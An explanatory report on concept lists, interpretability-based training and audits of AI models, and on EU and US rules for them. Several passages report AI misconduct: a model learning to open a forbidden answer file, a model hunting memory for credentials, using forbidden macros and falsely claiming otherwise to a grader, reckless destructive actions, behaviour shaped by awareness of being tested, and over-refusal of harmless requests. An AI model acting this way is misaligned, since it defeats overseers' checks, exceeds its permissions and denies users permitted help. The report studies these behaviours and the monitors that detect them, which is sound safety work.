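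The model received two sets of instructions. The first stated that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data also had a drain, and the model picked out 24 features for drains and similar tubes. The second did not mention drains and asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung. With these instructions, the model picked out 38 features, 18 of which were also among the first 24. The other 20 included features for electrodes on the chest, text printed on the image and the edges of the image. Penalties based on either set of features worked about as well as those based on drain labels.

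The second set of instructions resembles a short concept list. It listed the real signs of a collapsed lung, such as the visible edge of the lung and areas without lung markings, and described the forbidden concepts only as a category. Doctors could write such a list in advance even if they had never thought of electrodes or image edges. But the language model then determines what belongs in the category, and its instructions were to treat findings that merely tend to accompany the disease as spurious. The language model could therefore reject a real sign that the experts had left out.

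The procedure also relied on knowing which patients had drains. The researchers turned the chosen features into a direction by comparing X-rays that activated them strongly with X-rays that activated them weakly, all from a pool of 600 already balanced by diagnosis and drain. They also chose settings, such as the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on 100 other patients, which required knowing who had a drain. A developer who didn't know the shortcut would have neither the balanced pool nor the balanced validation set, and the experiment doesn't show how well the agent would do without them.

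### A concept that no training example shows

A language model can learn a forbidden concept from data in which nobody can see it. Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user too readily. They asked a model factual multiple-choice questions, told it its answer was wrong, and counted how often it changed its answer.

The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during a training stage that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, and more often in the rejected answers than the preferred ones. OLMo probably becomes more sycophantic because a larger model wrote the preferred answers and a smaller one wrote the rejected ones. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and OLMo seems to learn the overall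 difference between the two models.

Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Fel and colleagues found a direction for sycophancy by comparing conversations in which the model gave in with conversations in which it stood by a correct answer, then penalised the direction's influence on the model's preference between the two answers. With the Gradient × Input measure, sycophancy stayed close to its level before this training stage, and the model kept nearly all the benefits of the training on other tests. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other measures that had worked well on the bird task, such as Shuffle, failed here, so a developer can't assume that a penalty that works on one task will work on another.

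Two further experiments penalised what a model expresses instead of what it relies on. In the first, a model solved number puzzles and was told not to open a file containing the answer. Within ten training steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100%. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model's activations resembled those typical of forbidden actions. The model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. It also behaved better on chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, although it hadn't trained on chess.

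In the second, the penalty reduced a score for harmful answers from about 0.7 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models then refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With longer training, they produced lengthy moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the detector scored as harmless.

### Does the detector still work afterwards?

A developer who trains against a detector can't rely on the same detector alone to check the result, so Fel and colleagues tested the original detector after training and also fitted a new one of the same kind. The figures in the table are AUCs, except in the rows on the forbidden file, where they are accuracies averaged over the two classes.

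| Experiment | Original detector, before | Original detector, after | New detector, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Forbidden file, detector used only to set the reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Forbidden file, training directly through the detector | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, training directly through the detector | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

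The original detector became nearly useless in some runs, and a developer who trusted it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. A new detector recovered most of the concepts. The original detector degraded much less when it only influenced the reward, keeping an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 for harmful answers.

To fit a new detector, the developer needs reliable examples of the concept, which are easy to get for a forbidden file but not for something like deception. The results on harmful answers come from one training run per setting. Fel and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their mostly favourable findings hold for the largest models and longest training runs.

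### The dispute over training on internals

Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". They want to use tools that read internals only for the final check, not during training. If a model stops showing bad behaviour after training against such a tool, the model may have improved, or the tool may have stopped working. Researchers need a second detector that played no part in training to tell which happened.

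The final check is becoming more important because the alternatives are getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of its reasoning.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a Google DeepMind employee, argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internals are a worse target than outputs. It adds that some requirements, such as giving an answer for the right reasons, may be easier to state in terms of internals. The author also doubts that tools for reading internals are good enough yet to serve as the final check.

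One commenter replied that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies will probably use a technique that appears to solve a problem unless someone has already shown that it damages the detectors. The author answered that outside researchers could easily test for such damage, which makes the research more urgent.

The two sides are closer on when the technique is risky. The author expects less trouble when the model has another good way to do the task, because training then pushes less against the rule. Similarly, the theory in Fel and colleagues' paper predicts more pressure to return to a forbidden concept the more that concept would still reduce the model's errors. This is reassuring for the bird classifier, which can use the bird itself, but less so for an informative cue such as surgical ink.

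They disagree more about updating the detector during training. The author thinks repeated updates will eventually make the concept unreadable. Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every 100 steps for the bird classifiers and every 10 steps for sycophancy, because a fixed direction became outdated. Sycophancy remained perfectly readable, but some of the bird classifiers lost the background altogether, so the evidence is mixed.

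The dispute matters less for many entries on a medical concept list than for language models, because a developer can add rulers, ink or band-aids to test pictures without needing a detector. The critics' worry applies more strongly to concepts that a tester can't add or remove, such as a language model's intention to deceive.

Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and a different set for the final check. Training tools run constantly, so they need to use little compute, while the final check can use slower, more thorough ones. The company concedes that the idea is untested and that many current tools share the same assumptions, so they could fail together. Fel and colleagues checked their models mainly with probes, which are closely related to the directions they had penalised, so their results don't test this proposal.

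Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Forgetting a concept is a stricter goal than not relying on it, but in both cases good behaviour on a test doesn't establish what has changed inside the model.

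Goodfire has a financial interest in the answer. It announced intentional design together with a $150 million investment that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI later considered buying the company, whose backers include Anthropic. But the paper reports some results unfavorable to Goodfire, including the failed detectors, and the company has published code that others can use to check the findings.

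OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that assess OpenAI's models and monitoring systems. If OpenAI also adopted Goodfire's training methods, Goodfire would be assessing models that those methods had helped to shape, and someone else would need to do the final check.

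## Does the approach carry over to general-purpose language models?

The approach carries over to particular uses of a language model, but not easily to the model as a whole. A bank that uses a chatbot to assess loans can write down that gender must not affect the result, and an auditor can test this inside the model. Across all of a chatbot's uses, hardly any concept is always expected or always forbidden. One company fixed a vocabulary of more than 33,000 concepts before training a language model, but the vocabulary doesn't specify which of them the model should use.

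### From entries to rules

A melanoma classifier has one task, so the rule "must not rely on body hair" applies to every picture. The same language model might help with a thriller, a contract and a medical question. It needs the concept of poison both to write the thriller and to refuse when someone asks how to poison a neighbour.

In an experiment by Anthropic, an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview was asked to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but it lacked the credentials to sign the change and searched the computer's memory for them. A sparse autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model stopped searching and continued the task by ordinary means. When they moderately strengthened it, the model also searched less, because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other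 situations, slight strengthening made misconduct more common, and only stronger steering led to refusals. A rule that the model must not rely on "unsafe code" could therefore remove the concept that leads it to refuse.

The right rule can also depend on who is using the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a legitimate purpose can apply for access to Mythos.

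Entries for a language model therefore have to include a context. These are invented examples:

| Context | Concept | The model... |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a loan | Applicant's gender | must not rely on it |
| Writing a letter to the same applicant | Applicant's gender | may rely on it to choose "Mr" or "Ms" |
| Suggesting a diagnosis | Patient's sex | should rely on it where it matters medically |
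| Answering a factual question | User's opinion | must not rely on it |
| Answering a request to plan an attack | Harm | should rely on it to refuse |
| Any | Being tested | may encode it, must not behave differently because of it |

The rule on opinions is close to the one Fel's team enforced in their sycophancy experiment. The first two rows show that even the context may not be specific enough. If the model decides on the loan and writes the letter in one reply, it must not use gender to choose the word "declined", but gender is useful for choosing "Ms". An auditor would have to test the decision separately from the rest of the text.

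Nobody could write such rules for everything, since 33,000 concepts and only 100 contexts would make 3.3 million combinations. Developers would have to choose the few that matter most and leave the rest unspecified. This weakens one of the main advantages of a concept list, which is that an unlisted concept is a reason to investigate. That works in a melanoma audit, but in a general-purpose model almost every concept would be unlisted.

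A person or program also has to recognise the context. Someone who asks about poison "for a novel" may not be writing one, and it would then be a mistake to apply the rule for fiction instead of the stricter rule for crime.

### Steerling-8B and its library of concepts

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned a fixed set of named concepts throughout its training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains how the company built the library, which it calls Atlas:

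1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents, producing 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags and discarded incoherent groups. A language model named the remaining groups, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
3. The researchers trained a smaller network to recognise the resulting concepts and used it to label 11 billion passages. These contained about 1.5 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

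The final library has 33,732 concepts. About 33,600 of them came from the text in this way, so their subjects reflect the training data, with 38% about science and 8% about medicine. The researchers drew up only the remaining 126 or so, including 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 categories related to AI safety. Someone could use Atlas as a vocabulary for writing rules, but it doesn't mark any concept as expected or forbidden.

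The labels are useful but rough. A language model rated their relevance to new passages at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present. The labels also record only which concepts a passage contains, and nobody checked that the unlisted concepts were absent.

Guide Labs tested the concepts' names on people too. Participants first saw only the words most typical of a concept. They considered the words a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent in 17%. They then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts. The names therefore seem to fit the words, though this doesn't show that the trained model uses each concept in the same sense.

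### How much passes through the named concepts?

Steerling-8B has an additional layer just before its output. The layer splits the activations for each token into three parts:

activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept has its own direction. The layer estimates how strongly each concept is present, multiplies its direction by that strength and adds up the results. It does the same for about 100,000 unknown concepts, which are unnamed and which the model learns by itself. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token. The remainder is whatever these concepts leave out.

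The step from this layer to the output is linear, so the score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of three contributions, one from each part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* measures the share that comes from concepts as follows:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

The concept contribution averaged 0.876 for the model before instruction tuning, the stage in which it learned to answer users. This figure doesn't measure how much a concept list could govern, because it counts the unknown concepts in full, and a rule about "gender" can act directly only on the known, named ones. Suppose the known concepts contribute 6 to a token's score, the unknown ones 1 and the remainder 1. The concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, and three quarters of the score comes from known concepts. If the known and unknown values are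 swapped, the concept contribution is still 0.875, but only one eighth of the score comes from known concepts.

The remainder also means that the layer doesn't block any information from reaching the output, because the three parts add up to the original activations by definition. Guide Labs tried leaving the remainder out, but the model's performance dropped too much. Instead, it randomly switched the remainder off during training so that the model would depend on it less.

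Even the named part may not mean what its label suggests. The paper's example is a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, which is the leakage found in earlier concept bottlenecks. To limit this, the researchers often replaced the model's concept estimates with the labels from Atlas during the first stage of training. They phased this out in the next stage because a model in use has no labels.

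The layer's position is probably a bigger limitation, because nearly all of the model's computation happens before it. If a bank used Steerling-8B to assess loans, the earlier layers could use an applicant's gender to classify the applicant as a bad risk. The concept layer might then show a large contribution from "credit risk" and none from "gender". Guide Labs acknowledges that the design doesn't make every part of the model understandable.

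Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept while the model writes. After the first stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Further training raised a language model's rating of how clearly the chosen concept appeared in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. But this test measured adding a concept, while enforcing a ban requires removing one, and information about the removed concept could remain in the unknown concepts or the remainder.

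### What the concept layer costs

To find out whether the layer makes models worse, Guide Labs trained small models with and without it, varying the compute about a thousandfold. For models that write one token at a time, ten times as much compute lowered the prediction error by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. The difference probably arises because the layer holds back the smallest models most, not because it speeds up learning. It takes up 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The experiments showed no sign that the layer does more harm at larger scales.

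The researchers also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's error and interpretability. They predicted an error of 2.61 and measured 2.72. All four interpretability measures improved with compute among the small models, but the predictions for Steerling-8B depended on which formula they used. For the overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, one formula predicted 2.16 and another 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, better than the first prediction but worse than the second.

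Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores in per cent. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
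| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The company reports that Steerling-8B scored about 10% below the average of the other models before instruction tuning. Afterwards, it scored about 26% below. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. They are also old by the standards of late 2026, so it remains unclear how much the layer would lower a leading model's performance.

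Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability has few drawbacks, but its paper reports several setbacks. One was a fall in the model's general knowledge during the second half of the first training stage, which the researchers blame on a poorly chosen training schedule and not on the concepts.

### Steering a decision from the inside

An auditor can test a rule in one context without a specially built model. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, January 2026) describes a method for this. The auditor first describes how an organisation will use the model, then writes a requirement for each concept. The requirement is either "invariance", meaning the answer must stay the same when the concept changes, or "dependence", meaning the answer must change too.

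To test invariance to gender in loan decisions, the researchers:

1. Found a concept direction for gender, using sentences that reflect gender stereotypes. They gave more weight to sentences that the model itself associated strongly with women or men. A direction used to change a model's activations is called a steering vector.
2. Gave the model loan applications that listed the applicant's gender as "unknown".
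3. Removed whatever the activations still contained along the gender direction, then added the steering vector v multiplied by a number λ. They repeated this for values of λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine).
4. Fitted a straight line to the model's answers. The slope of the line measures how sensitive the model is to gender.

Suppose the predicted chance of bad credit is 42% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 38% at 1. The slope is then −2 percentage points per unit of λ. The model meets the requirement if the absolute value of the slope is at most a threshold ε. As with other audit rules, someone should choose ε before seeing the results. Unlike TCAV, the method measures the size of the effect.

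Cyberey and colleagues tried this on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. They left out medical questions where the patient's sex could affect the right answer, so the requirement already depended on context.

The usual alternative is to change the prompt, for example by replacing "male" with "female" or one first name with another. The table compares the methods for credit scoring. A negative number means the model was less likely to predict bad credit for women than for men.

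| Model | Steering | Changing the stated gender | Changing names used almost only by one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

Changing only the stated gender would have made Llama 3.1 look nearly neutral. Steering suggested that the model was biased, and the test with names confirmed it, which is good evidence that the steering vector had picked up something that affects real answers. But the effect of names shrank to −1.26 when the researchers included slightly less one-sided names, so the measured bias depends heavily on which names a tester chooses. The test with names also detected the bias without access to the model's internals.

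Steering also had the advantage of changing the influence of other details, such as credit history, less than adding names did. Steering changed the share of variation in the answers that came from each detail by at most 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. A name may suggest age or social class as well as gender.

The results for criminal trials are harder to interpret. The models had to decide whether to convict a defendant based only on a transcript of something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, switching the dialect changed the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering gave a score of 19.7. But a second steering vector for race, made from different texts, gave only 4.6.

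When the researchers instead stated the defendant's race in the prompt, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points. Steering towards "Black" made all four convict more often. Cyberey and colleagues see this as evidence that changing prompts is unreliable. The tests may instead measure different things. Developers may have trained the models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and the first steering vector came from dialect, not race. A court clerk who typed in a defendant's race would get the behaviour that the prompt test measured, so an auditor should run both tests.

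In admissions and medicine, both methods found differences below one percentage point for most models, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. Steering does assume that a single direction can represent a concept. An auditor could also steer by the same amount in meaningless directions to learn how much the answers change regardless of the concept.

### What Anthropic checks before a release

Developers also look for particular concepts inside leading models. The examples below come from Anthropic, so they don't show how common such checks are elsewhere.

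In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on safety tests, Anthropic describes starting with "a list of prespecified concepts". These included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The researchers then added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts, so they chose only part of the list in advance. The list contained things to watch for, but no rules on when the model may rely on them.

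The researchers found sparse autoencoder features for these concepts and regularly checked them on transcripts from training. A program flagged a transcript if a feature was more active on it than on 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed harmless cases, such as fiction about deception, before people read the most worrying groups. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but didn't train directly against the features.

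In one flagged transcript, the model searched for files about how its work would be scored while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another case, the instructions forbade macros, a kind of small program. The model used them anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. It never mentioned a grader in writing, but a second tool, a language model trained to put activations into words, described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

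The autoencoder had no feature for thinking about graders, possibly because it was too small. A concept on the list can therefore go unnoticed. The tool that describes activations can also invent details. Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of the model, which may differ from the one it released.

Awareness of being tested has received the most attention, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. In behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed this awareness, mostly without mentioning it in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, the figure was about 0.3%. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, and reports only modest effects on behaviour so far.

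Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, even though its internals indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions. A model has to recognise harm in order to refuse, but evidently it can recognise harm and still go ahead.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a more explicit standard. A judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10 on defined internal states. For awareness of being tested, a score of 6 or more meant that the awareness appeared to shape a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Scoring transcripts this way comes closer to checking a rule about what the model relies on than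 counting how often a feature is active.

However, cheema objects that the system card barely indicates whether awareness of being tested made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had tried to measure this for an early version of Mythos Preview by weakening directions linked to that awareness. Misconduct rose moderately, mainly because the model helped more often with harmful requests. Misconduct was still less common than in two earlier Claude models without this change. Random directions, used as a control, had smaller or no significant effects. At least for that version, ordinary tests probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

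## Could regulators require a concept list and an audit of internals?

Regulators could require a concept list and an audit of internals, but the EU's AI Act, US guidance on medical devices and US credit law currently require neither. The EU does let an outside assessor look inside a model as a last resort. The list would be easier to introduce, because developers could add it to documentation they already have to write. An audit would need an agreed method, which researchers don't have yet.

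### Duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and programs that score borrowers or screen job applicants. Before selling one, the developer has to write technical documentation. Under *Annex IV*, this must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the training data, the accuracy for particular groups of people and the foreseeable risks. The people responsible for testing must date and sign the test reports.

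A developer could include a concept list among the design choices and assumptions, but doesn't have to. The annex also requires developers to document "the relevance of the different parameters", which sounds closer to a list of what the model relies on, but they could probably meet this requirement by describing the input variables or the training settings.

Three articles, also on the Commission's website, set standards for the finished system:

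- *Article 13* requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- *Article 14* requires that a human supervisor can interpret the output correctly, given the available tools, and can override or stop the system.
- *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the developer must state the accuracy in the instructions.

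None of these articles prescribes a method. A developer might supply heatmaps to help users interpret the output, although heatmaps can highlight a hospital tag even when the classifier ignores it. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, goes further and says that users should be able to understand how the system works. But a recital explains a law's purpose and doesn't create a duty by itself.

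The robustness requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act might not rule out every shortcut. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. A model that fails when a ruler is missing might not meet that standard, but one that relies on chest drains could, because its shortcut also works at other hospitals.

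*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A melanoma classifier sold today could therefore remain exempt for years.

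The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI medical devices fall under the high-risk rules. But LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission separately proposed moving them to a part of the Act where its duties apply less directly. The Omnibus has already moved machinery there, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into the machinery rules.

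### When an assessor may open a model

Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to check products. *Annex VII* gives this body full access to the training and test data when needed. The body can demand further tests, and must run its own if the developer's tests are inadequate. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking have failed. Article 43 of the original Act extends these powers to medical devices.

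This order makes sense for rulers and ink, which an assessor can test by changing pictures. It works less well for a cue that nobody has thought of. The assessor has to give reasons for opening the model, but can't point to a failed test if nobody knew to test for the cue. A concept list could provide a specific reason if, for example, the listed concepts accounted for only half of a classifier's accuracy.

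Developers of credit-scoring and recruitment systems can generally assess their own products without a notified body. National authorities can investigate later, and *Article 74* lets them see the source code if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the developer's data and documents have proved insufficient. But a neural network's source code mainly describes how to build, train and run it, while the concepts it has learned are in its parameters. Article 74 doesn't mention parameters, although Annex VII does, so it is unclear whether the right to source code covers them.

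The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office broader powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The office can appoint outside experts, order the company to provide access and explanations, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers don't cover medical devices. So the EU has made chatbots easier to inspect than melanoma classifiers, even though dermatologists could write most of the concept list for a melanoma classifier and a complete list for a chatbot is hardly possible.

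The Commission could require a concept list without a new law. Article 11, as reproduced by DATUREX, lets it amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, so that the documentation contains everything needed to assess compliance. Parliament and the EU's member governments would have three months to object. But the list would have to help assess compliance with the Act's existing requirements. The Commission probably couldn't use this power to ban reliance on unlisted concepts.

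An auditor also needs data about the forbidden concept. To test whether a credit model relies on race, for example, the auditor generally has to know the race of some applicants, and European law tightly restricts the use of such data. An exception for detecting and correcting bias previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's 2026 regulation extends it to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but only where the data are strictly necessary.

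### Devices, loans and jobs in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly asks for evidence of how well a device performs. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), it recommends that manufacturers describe a model's inputs, outputs, architecture and features, explain how they selected the features and report performance for relevant groups of patients. For a formula that takes ten measurements, that description would list what the model uses. But a neural network that learns from photographs finds its own features, so a manufacturer could describe the inputs and architecture accurately without mentioning rulers, even if the network relied on rulers in the photographs. The FDA's recommendations also aren't binding, and they don't include a concept list or an inspection of internals.

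US credit law comes closer to regulating what a model relies on. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and describe factors the lender actually considered. For example, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, but may be able to cite too many missed payments.

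Regulation B also contains something like a short concept list. It forbids lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex and several other traits. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but must not count it against applicants aged 62 or over. However, the lender gives its reasons after each decision and doesn't have to state beforehand which concepts the model should use. A lender could also truthfully name "length of credit history" as a reason without knowing whether the network uses it partly as a stand-in for a forbidden trait.

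New York City requires an independent audit of some hiring software each year. The auditor can use the software's outputs to compare how often it selects or favours people of different sexes and races. This comparison can show that a résumé screener selects women less often, but not whether it relies on gender or on something else that differs between the male and female applicants.

### Precedents for committing in advance

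The FDA already lets manufacturers commit to a test before they know the result. A predetermined change control plan describes how a manufacturer intends to modify a device after approval. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in 2022, and the FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides them into three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the results that count as a pass.
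3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, the manufacturer of a melanoma classifier might plan to retrain it on pictures from new cameras. The protocol would specify the data, the tests and the minimum accuracy. If the retrained classifier passed, the manufacturer could release it without a new application. The EU's Annex IV similarly requires details of any changes the developer has planned.

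Change control plans usually specify performance rather than concepts, but a retrained classifier could reach the same accuracy by using different cues. A regulator could ask for a concept list in the plan, and the manufacturer would repeat the tests for rulers and ink after each retraining. Manufacturers also benefit from change control plans because they avoid filing a new application. Developers currently get no such benefit for writing a concept list, but a regulator could offer one by allowing more updates without review.

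US bank supervisors used to ask more directly whether a model worked for good reasons. Their 2011 guidance told banks to check a model's "conceptual soundness", as well as monitor the model and compare its predictions with what happened. To check soundness, reviewers examined the reasoning and evidence behind the model's design and choice of variables. In a traditional credit-scoring formula, people choose variables such as income and missed payments, so the formula shows what it relies on. If a neural network reads an applicant's bank statements instead, somebody has to list the concepts it is expected to use and check the network against that list.

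The supervisors withdrew this guidance on 17 April 2026, together with their 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It sets no enforceable standards, and Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the supervisors as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

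Banks can still test for conceptual soundness, but supervisors won't fault them merely for departing from the guidance. If regulators introduced concept lists through guidance alone, a later administration could withdraw them just as easily.

### How much access does an auditor need?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors often need more than a model's outputs. With white-box access, auditors can examine and change the model's parameters and activations, which helps them find failures and understand their causes. They also need what the paper calls outside-the-box access, which includes documentation, training data and the company's own test results. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or through an interface that lets them run tests without copying the model.

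A concept list would be outside-the-box information. An auditor could discover from a skin classifier's internals that it relies on the surrounding skin, but only the list would show whether the developer had intended this.

More access helps some audits more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how many of the audited model's layers it could see.

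In the first task, the auditor had to estimate how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. Access to more layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the outputs.

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50 no matter how many queries it made. Seeing the classifier's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

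The third task was to recognise when a language model was lying. Access to one internal layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and further layers added little. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, the auditor reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.90). But even with the most data and full access, the AUC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor hadn't trained on.

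None of these tasks is a concept audit, and the classifiers in the first two were tiny. But the results suggest that a regulator should decide how much access to require for each concept on a list. To test whether a model relies on rulers, an auditor mainly needs many pictures with and without them. Access to internals is more valuable if the developer might manipulate the answers, or if the tester can't directly change the concept in the input, such as a patient's sex in an X-ray. The poor results on new kinds of lies also suggest that a regulator shouldn't approve a detector for a whole category, such as "deception", after testing it on only one type.

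### Auditors inside AI companies

Some AI companies now give outside evaluators much closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to employees'. METR and Goodfire are among OpenAI's four outside assessors, and Goodfire's work probably includes examining internals. But these arrangements are voluntary, and access to internals doesn't oblige anyone to check them against a list written in advance.

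The terms of an outside investigation can also be restrictive. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

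The White House has also set deadlines for outside audits. Six companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for "internal controls" are due by 31 January 2027. This term normally refers to a company's own procedures, not its models' activations, so an auditor could probably check these controls without examining a model's internals.

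### Auditing the methods and the reports

An auditor with full access still needs a way to tell whether a finding is sound. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but their methods had made them impossible to compare. A regulator who read only one of the first two studies would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

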